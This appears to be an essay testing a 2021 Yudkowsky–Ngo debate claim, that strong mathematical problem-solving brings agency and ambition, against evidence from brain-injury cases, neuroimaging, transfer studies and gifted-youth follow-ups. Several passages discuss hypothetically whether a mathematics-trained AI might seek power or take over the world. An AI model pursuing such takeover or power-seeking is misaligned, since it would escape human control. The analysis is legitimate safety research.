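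Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, asked how much of patients' trouble with other tests came from lower fluid intelligence. They compared 44 patients with frontal damage and 33 healthy people. Both groups had an estimated original IQ of about 110, but the patients now averaged 91 on a test of fluid intelligence and the healthy people 104. The patients also made about 13 errors in card sorting, compared with 8 for the healthy people. After adjusting for fluid intelligence, the researchers found that the patients sorted cards about as well as the healthy people.

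The same capacity may also help people stick to a goal that someone else has set. *Binet's Error* describes a task Duncan used to study "goal neglect". People watched pairs of letters and digits flash past, read out only the letters on one side, and switched sides on a cue. Patients with frontal damage can understand and remember such an instruction but still fail to act on it. Duncan found the same failure in healthy people with low fluid intelligence.

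The brain regions overlap too. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues traced the loss of fluid intelligence to damage in particular frontal and parietal areas (*Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*). Barbey, Colom and colleagues studied 182 patients and linked poor scores for both general intelligence and executive function, which includes planning and mental control, to damage in a common network (*An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*). This is fairly good evidence that solving new problems and controlling one's own behaviour during a task share machinery in the brain.

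The evidence is not conclusive. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites a study by Daniel Tranel and colleagues that found no link between frontal damage and lower scores on a matrix reasoning test. If only certain frontal areas matter, as Woolgar and colleagues believe, a comparison that groups all frontal injuries together could easily miss the effect. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* (2018) found that frontal patients were still clearly worse than healthy people at listing words after scores were adjusted for fluid intelligence, whereas Roca and colleagues had found no significant difference after that adjustment.

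Fluid intelligence also did not fully explain the patients' poor performance on the Hotel task, the test that most resembles running one's own day. People have 15 minutes to sample five jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading, and ideally spend three minutes on each. Roca and colleagues added up how far each person's times were from that ideal. Healthy people were off by 319 seconds on average, and patients by 585. (Someone who divides the time equally among only four jobs is off by 360 seconds, and among only three, by 720.) The patients did worse than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence, both on this task and on a test of noticing when a character in a story had unintentionally said something hurtful.

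Only about 20 patients took these two tests, and part of the remaining gap could come from errors in measuring fluid intelligence. But the same measure fully explained the card sorting results in the larger group. Frontal damage can probably cause at least two kinds of trouble. One is a general loss that makes most new problems harder, and the other affects people mainly when they have to organise their own time or understand other people.

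### Which parts of agency can go missing?

Self-starting is the one of the four parts of broader agency that people can most clearly lose while still solving problems. LD, the professor and the bridge player all reasoned well when someone prompted them. This weakens any claim that people can solve a problem only if they would have started on it unprompted. But the loss was not total in every patient. One of Laplane's patients, who was otherwise inert, felt an absolute need to count until he reached a multiple of nine, so some of his mental activity still began unprompted.

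The evidence on persistence is less clear. A team in Marseille, whose work Habib quotes, noticed that their inert patients also tended to stop partway through an activity unless someone kept them going. An examiner does this during a test, so LD's scores show that he could solve a series of short problems with someone beside him, but not that he could have stayed with one problem for a week. The patients with frontal damage, by contrast, often persisted with a single task but lost sight of the larger plan. Nobody seems to have tested whether regular reminders could get either kind of patient through a project like Wiles's years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

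EVR's case is most relevant to how people choose goals. He could work towards a goal that a psychologist gave him but was very bad at choosing his own. This may hardly matter for someone solving problems set by others, but it would matter a great deal in research. A mathematician with EVR's injury might do well in an examination but never decide what to work on next.

Reach suffers along with the other parts of agency. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* describes KD, a 41-year-old man who became apathetic after strokes in the basal ganglia. He lost his job and then lacked the impetus even to claim unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving house he never set up his music system. EVR kept making deals with other people that went badly. As far as anyone could tell, neither man's ordinary intelligence was enough to keep his affairs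 in order.

These patients are few, and doctors tend to publish the most striking cases. None of the tests came close to research mathematics. A matrix puzzle takes a minute or two, and even the architect's task took only two hours. Adults who fall ill can also draw on what they learned before. The professor built up his knowledge over decades of getting up at three in the morning, and the businessman presumably learned bridge when he still wanted to win. Their skills could survive the loss of initiative even if people need initiative to acquire such skills.

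Injuries in infancy are a better test of that possibility. Damasio's group later described two young adults who had suffered frontal damage before they were 16 months old. One, a woman, made no plans for her future, did not look for work and could not keep the jobs others found for her. Both scored normally on tests of intelligence and school achievement, so they had learned school subjects without ever being able to run their lives. But they still had initiative, and often got into trouble by acting on impulse. There seems to be no comparable record of a child who never started anything unprompted and still became good at mathematics. Such a child would have to learn it entirely from problems set by other people.

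## Does human mathematics reuse thinking about tools and people?

The studies of brain injury suggest that solving new problems and managing one's own behaviour depend partly on the same areas of the brain. In 2021 Yudkowsky made a more specific claim, that people prove theorems by reusing their reasoning about chipped handaxes and about other humans. This could mean that mathematical thinking evolved from practical and social thinking. It could also mean that a mathematician's brain uses the same mechanisms today for mathematical, practical and social thinking, or that the skills carry over, so that someone who gets better at proofs also gets better at making tools or dealing with people.

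Two abilities can have a common origin, use the same parts of the body, or improve with the same practice, but none of these guarantees the others. A bat's wing and a human hand have a common origin, but a bat can't hold a hammer. People play the piano and tie knots with the same fingers, but practicing the piano doesn't teach them to tie knots.

### Where did mathematical thinking come from?

Written numerals are about 5,000 years old and proofs about 2,500, so natural selection has had no time to build a brain area for either. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks that cultural inventions take over circuits that evolved for something similar and can still adapt during childhood. He calls this neuronal recycling. Reading, for example, takes over a patch of visual cortex that was already good at recognising shapes. In lecture slides, Dehaene (2017) proposed that higher mathematics recycles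 areas involved in time, number and space.

That list doesn't include tools or people. Infants and untrained monkeys have a rough sense of number, and the ancestors of humans and monkeys separated more than 20 million years before anyone made a handaxe. If Dehaene is right, mathematics and toolmaking may both draw on an older understanding of space and quantity, rather than one having come from the other. The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez objected in 2017 that infants and animals have only a sense of quantity. He argued that exact numbers are a product of culture, and some languages have words for only the first few.

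The mathematician Keith Devlin traced mathematical thinking to thinking about people. In *The Math Gene* (2000), he argued that mathematics became possible when humans acquired language and could think about things that were not in front of them. Following the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, he supposed that people used much of this new ability for gossip. On his account, mathematicians keep track of the relationships between numbers or shapes much as other people follow the characters in a soap opera. Devlin had little direct evidence for this account, and it fits poorly with patients who have lost most of their language to brain damage but can still do algebra.

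The linguist George Lakoff and Núñez proposed in the same year that people understand mathematics through metaphors based on their bodies. In one metaphor, adding is like putting two heaps of objects together. This doesn't work for 2 − 5, because nobody can take five stones from a heap of two. But someone who thinks of numbers as steps along a path can walk back past the starting point to −3. Of the three theories, this one best supports the handaxe half of Yudkowsky's premise, because it starts from handling objects and moving around. The mathematician James Madden complained in a review that the people in their book mostly conceptualise, while real mathematicians also explore, make conjectures and monitor their own thinking. The theory may therefore explain how people understand negative numbers without explaining how they find proofs.

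### Mathematicians in a scanner

Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, compared 15 professional mathematicians with 15 equally educated specialists in subjects such as literature and history. While lying in a scanner, everyone listened to 72 statements about algebra, analysis, geometry and topology and 18 about history and nature, and had four seconds to decide whether each was true, false or meaningless. One of the mathematical statements was that a finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant, and one of the others was about whether debtors in ancient Greece became slaves.

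The mathematicians correctly judged 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general-knowledge statements. The non-mathematicians got 64% right on general knowledge but only 37% on mathematics, where guessing would give 33%.

When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose on both sides of the brain in the intraparietal sulci (grooves towards the top and back of the head), part of the lower temporal lobe, and the upper prefrontal cortex. All four branches of mathematics produced much the same pattern. These areas barely overlapped with those that respond to sentences, and the small overlap in the group average was not significant when Amalric and Dehaene analysed each person separately. The mathematics areas also responded to simple sums such as 7 − 2 and to the sight of numerals.

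This supports Dehaene's theory and counts against Devlin's, at least for trained adults. Amalric and Dehaene accept that language might help children acquire mathematical concepts. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari pointed out in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* that the scans don't show whether learning arithmetic lays the foundation for higher mathematics or becoming a mathematician changes how a person does arithmetic.

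For the handaxe premise, it matters more that these areas largely coincide with the multiple-demand system, which becomes active in many kinds of difficult task. It includes the frontal and parietal areas where damage lowers fluid intelligence. Amalric and Dehaene doubted that the system serves all hard thinking, because the easiest mathematical statements activated it more than the hardest statements about general knowledge. But judging a general-knowledge statement, such as one about what happened to Greek debtors, is largely a matter of remembering. They suggest that the network is for flexible, abstract reasoning about new questions and does little when stored knowledge is enough. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* adds that areas active in calculation also respond to the complexity of simple sound patterns, which have no obvious mathematical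 content. The multiple-demand system is the brain's best candidate for equipment that works out what one doesn't already know, which is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Judging a statement and finding a proof

Amalric and Dehaene gave people four seconds to judge each statement, which is too short to prove one. Zaker (2019), in *A memory theoretic approach for investigating the roles of language and intuition*, objected that people judging so quickly will recall related facts and connect a few of them, whereas research mostly involves holding new material in working memory and transforming it. He thought inner speech might be important in that work. Amalric and Dehaene had tried to choose statements that nobody would know by heart, so their task required some reasoning, but it was closer to recognising a true statement than to discovering why it is true.

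In *The human brain and mathematics*, Davis and McGowen (2021) called producing proofs one of the great mysteries that these findings raise. They thought the usual scanning method was unsuitable for work that lasts many minutes. In one of their examples, each pair of six points is joined by a red or a blue line, and the task is to explain why three of the points must form a triangle of a single colour.

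Someone who thinks of starting from one point has nearly finished the proof. Five lines leave that point, so at least three of them have the same colour, say red. If any line joining the other ends of those three is red, it completes a red triangle. If none is, the lines joining those ends form a blue triangle. We can learn something from the scans about how a mathematician would judge this theorem, but very little about how they would think of starting from one point.

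### Where to strike the stone

Making a handaxe is also harder than it looks. For *Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking* (2015), Stout, Hecht and colleagues taught six archaeology students to make stone tools. The students practised for an average of 167 hours over 22 months, and the researchers scanned their brains three times. In the scanner, the students watched videos of half-finished tools with the next strike marked. They had to judge sometimes whether the strike would detach the flake shown, and at other times whether it was in the right place for the intended tool.

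The second question involves a little goal-directed search, because the student has to judge whether a step brings the finished tool closer. With training, students improved at this question but not at the first. Those who were better at judging handaxes in the scanner also tended to make relatively thinner handaxes, which take more skill. There was no clear link of this kind for simply knocking flakes off a stone, an older technique in which a badly chosen strike matters less.

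By the last scan, students made more correct decisions about where to strike when part of their left upper prefrontal cortex was more active, though this accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Activity in part of the right intraparietal sulcus was also associated with better decisions. With so few students, each result is weak evidence on its own. But *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making* describes a wider set of experiments, most of which suggest that making more complex tools requires more working memory and mental control.

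Mathematics and toolmaking therefore involve some of the same large regions. Davis and McGowen note that the intraparietal sulci also help people point, reach, grasp and manipulate objects. However, the sulci contain several parts with different functions. The part that mattered for toolmaking was a visual area towards the back, while the strongest responses to mathematics were further forward. Even if the locations matched exactly, the two tasks might not use the same cells, because the scanner in the mathematics study measured cubes of tissue 1.5 millimetres wide, each containing roughly 100,000 neurons.

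In 2016, Jason Fischer and his colleagues asked people which way an unstable tower of blocks would fall, and compared this with a question about the colours of the same blocks. Judging the fall activated frontal and parietal areas that overlapped with both the multiple-demand system and areas for using tools and planning actions. Mathematics therefore probably shares some neural machinery with practical reasoning about objects, though nobody appears to have scanned the same people proving theorems and making stone tools.

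Even that experiment would provide little evidence about origins. *From fossils to mind* points out that such experiments involve modern brains performing ancient tasks, and it remains unclear what happened in the brain of a *Homo erectus* making a handaxe.

### Reading other people

The evidence is much weaker for the other half of Yudkowsky's premise. In Amalric and Dehaene's study, mathematical statements reduced activity in part of the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Baron-Cohen (2000), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Autism*, listed this region among those that scans had linked to working out what other people think. This evidence is only indirect, because none of the statements required participants to work out what someone was thinking. In 2013, Anthony Jack and his colleagues more directly compared problems about people with problems about mechanical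 devices. Each kind reduced activity in areas used for the other.

Amalric and Dehaene also found that the mathematicians' visual areas responded more strongly to pictures of tools, and less strongly to pictures of faces, than the non-mathematicians' did. This is uncertain evidence that mathematics draws on thinking about tools and not on thinking about people. They advised caution because they didn't know whether mathematical training had caused the differences or whether the differences affected behaviour.

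A few individual cases are more informative. *A mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist with Asperger syndrome* (Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, 1999) reports tests of three men with what doctors now usually diagnose as a form of autism. One was a professor of mathematics who had won the Fields Medal, and the others were university students. The men looked at photographs of people's eyes and chose a word for each person's state of mind, such as "concerned" or "unconcerned". All three did badly, although they had no trouble telling men from women in the same photographs and did well on a test of physical reasoning.

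The professor is strong evidence that someone can reach the top of mathematics without being good at reading faces. But the photographs don't test the ability to work out what a rival knows and wants, which plotting against the rival requires. Someone who is slow to recognise an expression may still reason carefully about another person's beliefs. Yudkowsky spoke of reasoning about other humans, so the three men are evidence against only part of what he may have meant.

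Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that understanding minds is independent of IQ and of physical reasoning. To support full independence, they would also need evidence from people with the opposite pattern. In his 2000 chapter, Baron-Cohen suggested people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually lowers IQ but seemed to leave understanding of minds intact. Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan soon found that people with the syndrome had a strength in reading expressions that did not extend to reasoning about beliefs. This weakens the case for two fully separate abilities and supports the suspicion that the photographs measured only the quicker, more perceptual part of understanding people.

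A study of 15 boys with Asperger syndrome found a contrast similar to the one in the three men. The boys were better than other children at physical problems but worse at understanding people. In *Studies of Theory of Mind*, Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues left open whether this reflects two separate mechanisms or one that makes people better at one kind of problem and worse at the other.

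The example of these three men doesn't show that mathematicians in general are good with things and bad with people. Baron-Cohen (2002), in *Is Asperger Syndrome Necessarily Viewed as a Disability?*, described the strength of people like them as systemising, or understanding how inanimate things work. Researchers disagree about how closely systemising is related to mathematical ability. *The Empathizing-Systemizing Theory, Social Abilities, and Mathematical Achievement in Children* reports little evidence of a link after controlling for IQ and reading, while *Systemisers are better at maths* reports a link.

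### Does studying mathematics improve other thinking?

Teachers have claimed since Plato that mathematics trains the mind in general. Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis tested a modest version of this claim in 2013 by following students in England for a year, some taking advanced mathematics and others English literature. At the start and end of the year, the students judged whether conclusions followed from made-up rules, such as "if the letter is B, the number is 7".

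| Given | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The letter is B | The number is 7 | Yes |
| The number is not 7 | The letter is not B | Yes |
| The number is 7 | The letter is B | No |
| The letter is not B | The number is not 7 | No |

The mathematics students changed more than the literature students, mainly by getting better at rejecting the two conclusions that don't follow, although nobody had taught them this kind of logic. They did not get better at accepting the second valid conclusion. They seem to have learned to treat the rule as irrelevant unless the letter is B. This habit is useful for proving theorems, because most proofs start by assuming the "if" part and work towards the "then" part.

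Studying mathematics probably changes how people reason outside their lessons. However, the students had chosen their own subjects, so they might have developed differently anyway. Judging rules about letters and numbers is also much closer to mathematics than to persuading a committee.

Psychologists have had trouble finding far transfer, which is improvement on a task very different from the one practiced. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of training in working memory, chess, music and video games. Memory training helped people with similar memory tasks. The average benefit for unrelated abilities fell to zero once the researchers accounted for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. The students who could not apply Pólya's heuristics in new areas of mathematics fit this pattern.

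Ordinary schooling does better than short training courses. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob analysed data on more than 600,000 people in 2018 and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Mathematics may contribute to that, but a year at school also includes reading, science and a lot of practice at sitting tests. It also involves much more teaching than a typical training course, so the short experiments could have missed slow, general gains. Nobody seems to have checked whether people who learn to prove theorems become better at making tools or manipulating others.

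### Which kind of reuse does the 2021 argument need?

In a weak sense, mathematics almost certainly shares an origin with thinking about tools and people, since people must have built it out of abilities they already had. But this version of the claim helps Yudkowsky's argument least, because the history of the human brain doesn't settle what a machine trained to prove theorems would learn.

Shared machinery supports his argument more, and there is fairly good evidence that mathematics and practical reasoning share it. But his argument ultimately depends on something like the third claim, that getting better at proving theorems makes a mind better at thinking about tools and people. That claim has the least support from evidence about humans.

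As with the teaching of heuristics, Yudkowsky could reply that people already have a general ability to solve problems before their lessons start. Every mathematician spent years handling objects and dealing with family before reading a first proof. The machine he was worried about would have to build that ability from mathematics alone. No human has learned mathematics first, so the failure of far transfer in people is only weak evidence against him.

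Yudkowsky also expected the effect to depend on how capable the system was. In a discussion with Ngo about an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics, he thought that one with the general intelligence of a "village idiot" would probably not destroy the world. He was more concerned about one at Einstein's level. The students in the transfer studies were mostly learning the basics of a skill, so their results are weak evidence about what would happen at the highest levels of ability. The Fields medallist is a better test because he had reached such a level in mathematics, and this had not given him an ordinary ability to read faces.

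In the same conversation, Yudkowsky described designing molecular machines as lethally dangerous for an AI to do, but less dangerous than modelling human psychology in great detail. The human evidence for shared machinery is strongest for reasoning about physical things, and so for the kind of spread he feared less.

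## Are strong mathematical solvers more ambitious or effective outside mathematics?

Yudkowsky gave von Neumann as an example of someone whose human departures from ideal consequentialism had begun to fade. He said von Neumann had opinions about politics and was not a "very specialized hypernerd" who put all his intelligence into technical subjects. He suggested that von Neumann had also wondered whether he himself had a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much a person wants it. In the 1940s, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of such a function.

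The example suggests that people who are extremely good at mathematics also tend to choose their aims well and pursue them effectively in the world. Since the 1970s, researchers have followed thousands of mathematically talented teenagers into adult life, which provides better evidence on this than one man's biography.

### Von Neumann, Erdős and Perelman

A commenter under the published conversation doubted that von Neumann made trade-offs as someone with a consistent utility function would. He was terrified of dying at the end of his life, but he had overeaten for years and driven so recklessly that he supposedly wrecked a car about once a year.

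He and Yudkowsky could both be right, because a person can have great influence and still be inconsistent, looking after their own interests badly. Von Neumann helped design the first atomic bombs and later sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. It is also hard to prove inconsistency from a biography. Von Neumann may have enjoyed food and fast driving enough to accept the risk, then changed his mind when he became ill.

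Other famous mathematicians were very different. Paul Erdős wrote about 1,500 papers with around 500 collaborators. For decades he had no permanent home and travelled from one colleague's house to the next. He chose his own problems and persuaded hundreds of people to work on them, but he left much of his practical life, including his money, to friends. Perelman turned down his prizes, gave up his research post and withdrew from mathematics.

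Cases like these are weak evidence, partly because people can pick the ones that suit their argument and partly because fame distorts the sample. Suppose that of 10,000 mathematicians, 1,000 are very talented and 1,000 are very ambitious, and that the two traits are unrelated, so 100 people have both. If only those 100 become famous, every famous mathematician will be ambitious, even though talented people were no more likely than others to be ambitious. If either trait is enough for fame, 1,900 people become famous. Among them, only 100 of the 1,000 talented people are ambitious, compared with all 900 of the others, so talented people will seem less likely to be ambitious.

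### Forty years after a mathematics test

A better method is to choose people by their mathematical ability before anyone knows how their lives will turn out. The psychologist Julian Stanley started doing this in 1971 with the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. He gave bright 13-year-olds a college entrance exam that most Americans take at about 17, and used their mathematics scores to find those in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning.

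*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014), by David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell, reports on two groups from the study, one chosen in 1972–1974 and the other in 1976–1978. When surveyed in 2012 and early 2013, the first group was about 53 years old and the second about 48. Of the 1,037 males and 613 females in the two groups, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organisations. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles and 85 books, obtained 681 patents and won $358 million in grants.

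About 38 of these 1,650 people had reached the top of a large company, the kind of job Ngo contrasted with mathematics. That is far more than one would expect from a random group of Americans, but more than nine in ten of the participants were in none of the three elite groups.

The study had no comparison group of less talented children, so Lubinski, Benbow and Kell compared the participants with national rates. About 8% of participants had a patent, compared with roughly 1% of Americans. Between a quarter and two-fifths had a doctorate, depending on their sex and group, compared with just under 2% of Americans. These are large differences, but the participants may also have had better schools and more educated parents than most Americans. Stanley's project also set out to help talented children, so some of their success may be due to the project.

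*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% on ability tests before they were 13 with 586 graduate students from leading science, mathematics and engineering programmes. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally successful. The graduate students had already shown that they could persist with a subject, whereas the others had only done well on a test as children. This suggests that early ability predicts success well, but both groups were exceptional, so the comparison can't separate ability from the opportunities that usually come with it.

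### What the gifted wanted

In the 2012 survey, the men reported spending an average of 51 hours a week on work and career development over the previous 15 years, and the women 40. Asked the most they would work in their ideal job, 30% of the women and 7% of the men gave a figure below 40 hours a week. The men put more weight on making an impact and earning a high income, while the women put more on part-time work, close relationships and their communities. Both groups were very satisfied with their lives.

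Neither sex was mainly devoted to work. In the older group, 60% of the men and 69% of the women mentioned family when they explained what made their lives worth living, while only 12% and 14% mentioned work.

The people Lubinski, Benbow and Kell surveyed had all been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at 13, but they differed widely in how much they wanted a powerful career, and many had fairly ordinary ambitions. The researchers mostly compared men with women and did not ask people of average ability the same questions, so the survey can't show whether strong solvers are more ambitious than other people.

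### Olympiad medallists

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which high school students attempt six difficult problems, each worth seven points. Preparing for it can take years of persistence, but the contest itself requires little broader agency, because other people choose the problems and contestants have only a few hours to solve them.

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced the mathematical careers of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. About 22% of them went on to earn a doctorate in mathematics. Among contestants from the same country and year, ten extra points went with a rise of about ten percentage points in the chance of a doctorate. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictor of later achievement. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading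 mathematics departments. (Perelman had a perfect score in 1982.)

Skill at problems set by others is a good predictor of success in research, where people have to find their own problems. This is some evidence that solving problems and finding them go together within mathematics. It is less clear that the skill carries over to other careers. Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the current jobs of the 2,272 medallists. Those who scored ten points higher were about seven percentage points more likely to have an academic job in mathematics and two percentage points more likely to have one in another subject. They were not clearly more or less likely to have a job in industry that could be found online.

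The number of top solvers who work in industry is weak evidence of whether they are also much better at getting ahead in the world, because a medallist who becomes a professor is no longer available to run a company. The figures also count a junior programmer and a chief executive alike, as long as both have an online profile.

Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to earn a doctorate in mathematics. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. They had not obviously gone into other fields instead, since medallists from low-income countries were no more likely to have academic jobs in other subjects, and there was no clear evidence that more of them worked in industry.

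Agarwal and Gaule could not determine why. Poorer countries tend to have worse universities, and a talented person with little money may need a job that pays sooner. Contestants from these countries may care less about mathematics for its own sake and more about using the contest to get into a university. They may also train harder for the contest, in which case equal scores would not mean equal ability. Under every explanation except the last, equally good problem solvers pursued different aims because of their circumstances.

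### Ability and personality

Careers are an indirect measure of ambition, because they also depend on luck and other people's decisions. Personality questionnaires are more direct, though they rely mostly on what people say about themselves. *Of Anchors & Sails* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) combines research on 79 personality traits and 97 mental abilities from studies done between 1925 and 2013. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two things do not rise or fall together. The correlations are adjusted upwards to allow for measurement error.

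The table below uses their figures for general mental ability. The last column shows how many of every 100 people with above-average ability would also be above average in the trait, if both ability and the trait followed a bell curve. With no correlation, the number would be 50.

| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | Also above average in the trait, of 100 people above average in ability |
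|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | .40 | 63 |
| Industriousness | .32 | 60 |
| Activity (being energetic and busy) | .23 | 57 |
| Dominance | .11 | 54 |
| Striving for achievement | .04 | 51 |
| Assertiveness | −.03 | 49 |

The correlation of .32 between ability and industriousness is large by the standards of personality research, but it is not much use for predicting what one person is like. Differences in ability account for about a tenth of the variation in industriousness (.32 squared is about .10). Someone who scores higher than 84% of people on ability tests would, on average, be more industrious than about 63% of people. If the same relationships hold at the extremes, a typical person in the top 1% for ability would be more industrious than about 80% of people but more dominant than only about 62%.

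Of the traits in the table, dominance and assertiveness are the closest to reach, and both are only weakly related to ability. The figure for dominance comes from more than 400,000 people, though the one for assertiveness comes from only about 2,000. Ability is most strongly related to interest in ideas, which may affect what people choose to think about but need not make them want influence over anyone. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* similarly reports that only two of the five broad traits psychologists use most have reproducible links with giftedness. Gifted people tend to be more open to experience and less prone to negative emotions.

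Even the result for industriousness is less secure than it looks. Judging by the sample sizes in the detailed tables of *Personality-Intelligence Relations* (2023), more than 90% of its participants came from Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high school students. Stanek and Ones repeated their analyses without that survey in *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023). Most results changed little, but those that changed more tended to weaken.

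General mental ability also differs from mathematical ability. Industriousness correlated at .34 with achievement in mathematics, again mostly in Project Talent, but at −.08 with quantitative reasoning, for which most of the data came from elsewhere. Plausibly, hard-working pupils learn more of the mathematics they are taught but are no better at reasoning about new problems. If so, industriousness helps people learn mathematics, but being good at mathematics does not make them industrious.

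### What could explain the link?

Strong solvers seem to end up in influential positions more often than other people, at least in the United States, but there is much less evidence that they want influence more than others do. Abilities other than mathematics may explain their success, since children who reason exceptionally well about mathematics usually do well on other tests too. An attorney at a major firm, for example, has probably benefited more from reading and arguing well than from being good at algebra.

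Yudkowsky could accept this explanation, because he thought human mathematics relied on something close to a general ability that helps with both proving theorems and building companies. If general intelligence explains the link, that is some evidence that the two rely on shared machinery.

Schooling and opportunity are a greater problem for him, because they can connect mathematics with influence even if the two require different skills. If a university admitted people for their mathematics scores and a company recruited its managers from that university, mathematical ability would predict who became a manager even if it were useless in management. Money could have a similar effect. In a Vanderbilt Kennedy Center account of the study of precocious youth, Benbow said that both men and women had used their abilities to create resources, and that resources bring choice. On that view, talent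 gives people more freedom to act on their preferences, whatever those are.

All of these explanations are probably partly right, but the studies can't show how much each contributes. That would require comparing people with the same general intelligence, education and family background who differed only in mathematical ability. Neither the study of precocious youth nor the Olympiad study did that.

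### Why this can't show that agency is necessary

A claim that one trait is necessary for another is false if there are any exceptions, even if the two traits are strongly correlated. By the figures in the table, about 40 of every 100 people with above-average ability are less industrious than average, so above-average industriousness can't be necessary for above-average ability. The Fields medallist who was bad at reading faces is the same kind of exception for one social skill.

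The more modest claim that solvers need some minimum of agency is harder to test with these correlations. Everyone in these studies had at least enough initiative to get through a normal childhood and sit an exam. If mathematics required only a small amount of initiative and any more made no difference, initiative would not correlate with mathematical success in these studies, even though nobody could succeed without it. The strength of the correlation therefore can't settle whether agency is necessary.

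Ngo's objection that traits may occur together in people because of their history applies here too. Every car has an engine and wheels, and larger cars tend to have more powerful engines and larger wheels, but we couldn't learn from a survey of cars, however large, whether an engine can run without wheels. We would have to take an engine out of a car and start it. Studying the patients who lost their initiative but could still reason when prompted is closer to that experiment than studying any number of medallists.

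## How far can findings about people be carried over to machines?

Brain-injured patients can show which parts of agency a person needs to solve problems, but an AI system isn't a person with some of those parts missing. The argument from people to machines is that people who solve hard problems have some trait, so a machine that solves them will have it too. This works only if solving the problems requires the trait, since people may have it only because of how humans came to be. For example, mathematicians need sleep, but a theorem-proving program doesn't.

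Comparing people with another kind of solver would help show what hard problems require. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately and all have wings, which is good evidence that animals need wings to fly. If a machine that worked quite differently from people also set itself subgoals, that would be similar evidence that solving hard problems requires them. But today's AI systems learned largely from what people wrote, so when one sets a subgoal, it may be because the problem requires it or because people do it.

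Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the 2021 debate, thought differences between men and women might support Ngo's view that human history explains why people seek power. Yudkowsky replied that a female version of himself would still try to save or take over the world, because men and women follow the same reasoning once they are smart enough. On his view, a machine could develop the same ambitions just by reasoning well.

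### The genetic bottleneck

Children don't inherit what their parents learned, so each person has to rediscover, or learn from others, nearly everything the previous generation knew. Ngo called this the genomic bottleneck. It means evolution favours children who can learn whatever their surroundings require, and who want food, company and status enough to make the effort. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo said the bottleneck had made people better at new tasks and also "more agentic" than they would otherwise have been, and Yudkowsky called this indisputable.

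The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each carrying at most two bits, for a total of at most 750 megabytes. A brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections among 86 billion neurons, and it takes about 36 bits to pick out one neuron from that many. Listing where every connection goes would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, so genes can only supply general rules for growing a brain.

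One objection is that most of the genome is junk, so evolution had room to encode more knowledge if inheriting it had been useful. Defenders of the idea replied that storage matters less than two other obstacles. Nothing writes a person's experience back into their genes, and genes affect the brain so indirectly that they can make a child interested in people but can't teach it to add. Ngo agreed that the burden of a large genome was probably not the main reason people inherit so little knowledge. He said he would be wrong if inherited knowledge were not very useful. He thought this unlikely, but admitted that it might explain why deer can walk soon after birth and babies can't.

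The neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses the same term but argues that animals rely mainly on innate structure, which the genome stores in compressed form, while AI relies mainly on learning. Someone who labelled an object every second for a year would have only about 30 million examples to learn from. He and Ngo can both be right if people inherit mostly instincts, drives and ways of learning, and have to learn mathematics themselves.

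Engineers can avoid the bottleneck. Training stores what a neural network learns directly in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. Pope uses this difference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* to argue against expecting AI systems' abilities to suddenly become much more general. He points out that brains had always learned far more than genes, but most of what each brain learned was lost when it died, until culture began to preserve it. Human abilities then rose quickly, without any sudden improvement in how brains learn. Yudkowsky expected some theorem provers to develop dangerous abilities more slowly, partly because their training would impose no similar bottleneck.

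Training does impose some compression, however. DeepSeek-V3, the language model from which DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, has 671 billion weights and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 22 for each weight. It can't store all of that text word for word, so it has to find patterns that cover many cases. Ngo argued in late September 2021 that a system has to understand patterns more abstractly to memorise more of them. Yudkowsky agreed, but doubted that systems exactly like GPT could reach the depth of human understanding this way. A machine may therefore become a general learner without the genetic bottleneck, though it has less need for the drives that make a child learn.

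### Brains that evolved for other work

Ngo thought that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world, because evolution had suited human brains to seeking power more than to research. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said Ngo would overestimate the difference until he knew what the two abilities have in common.

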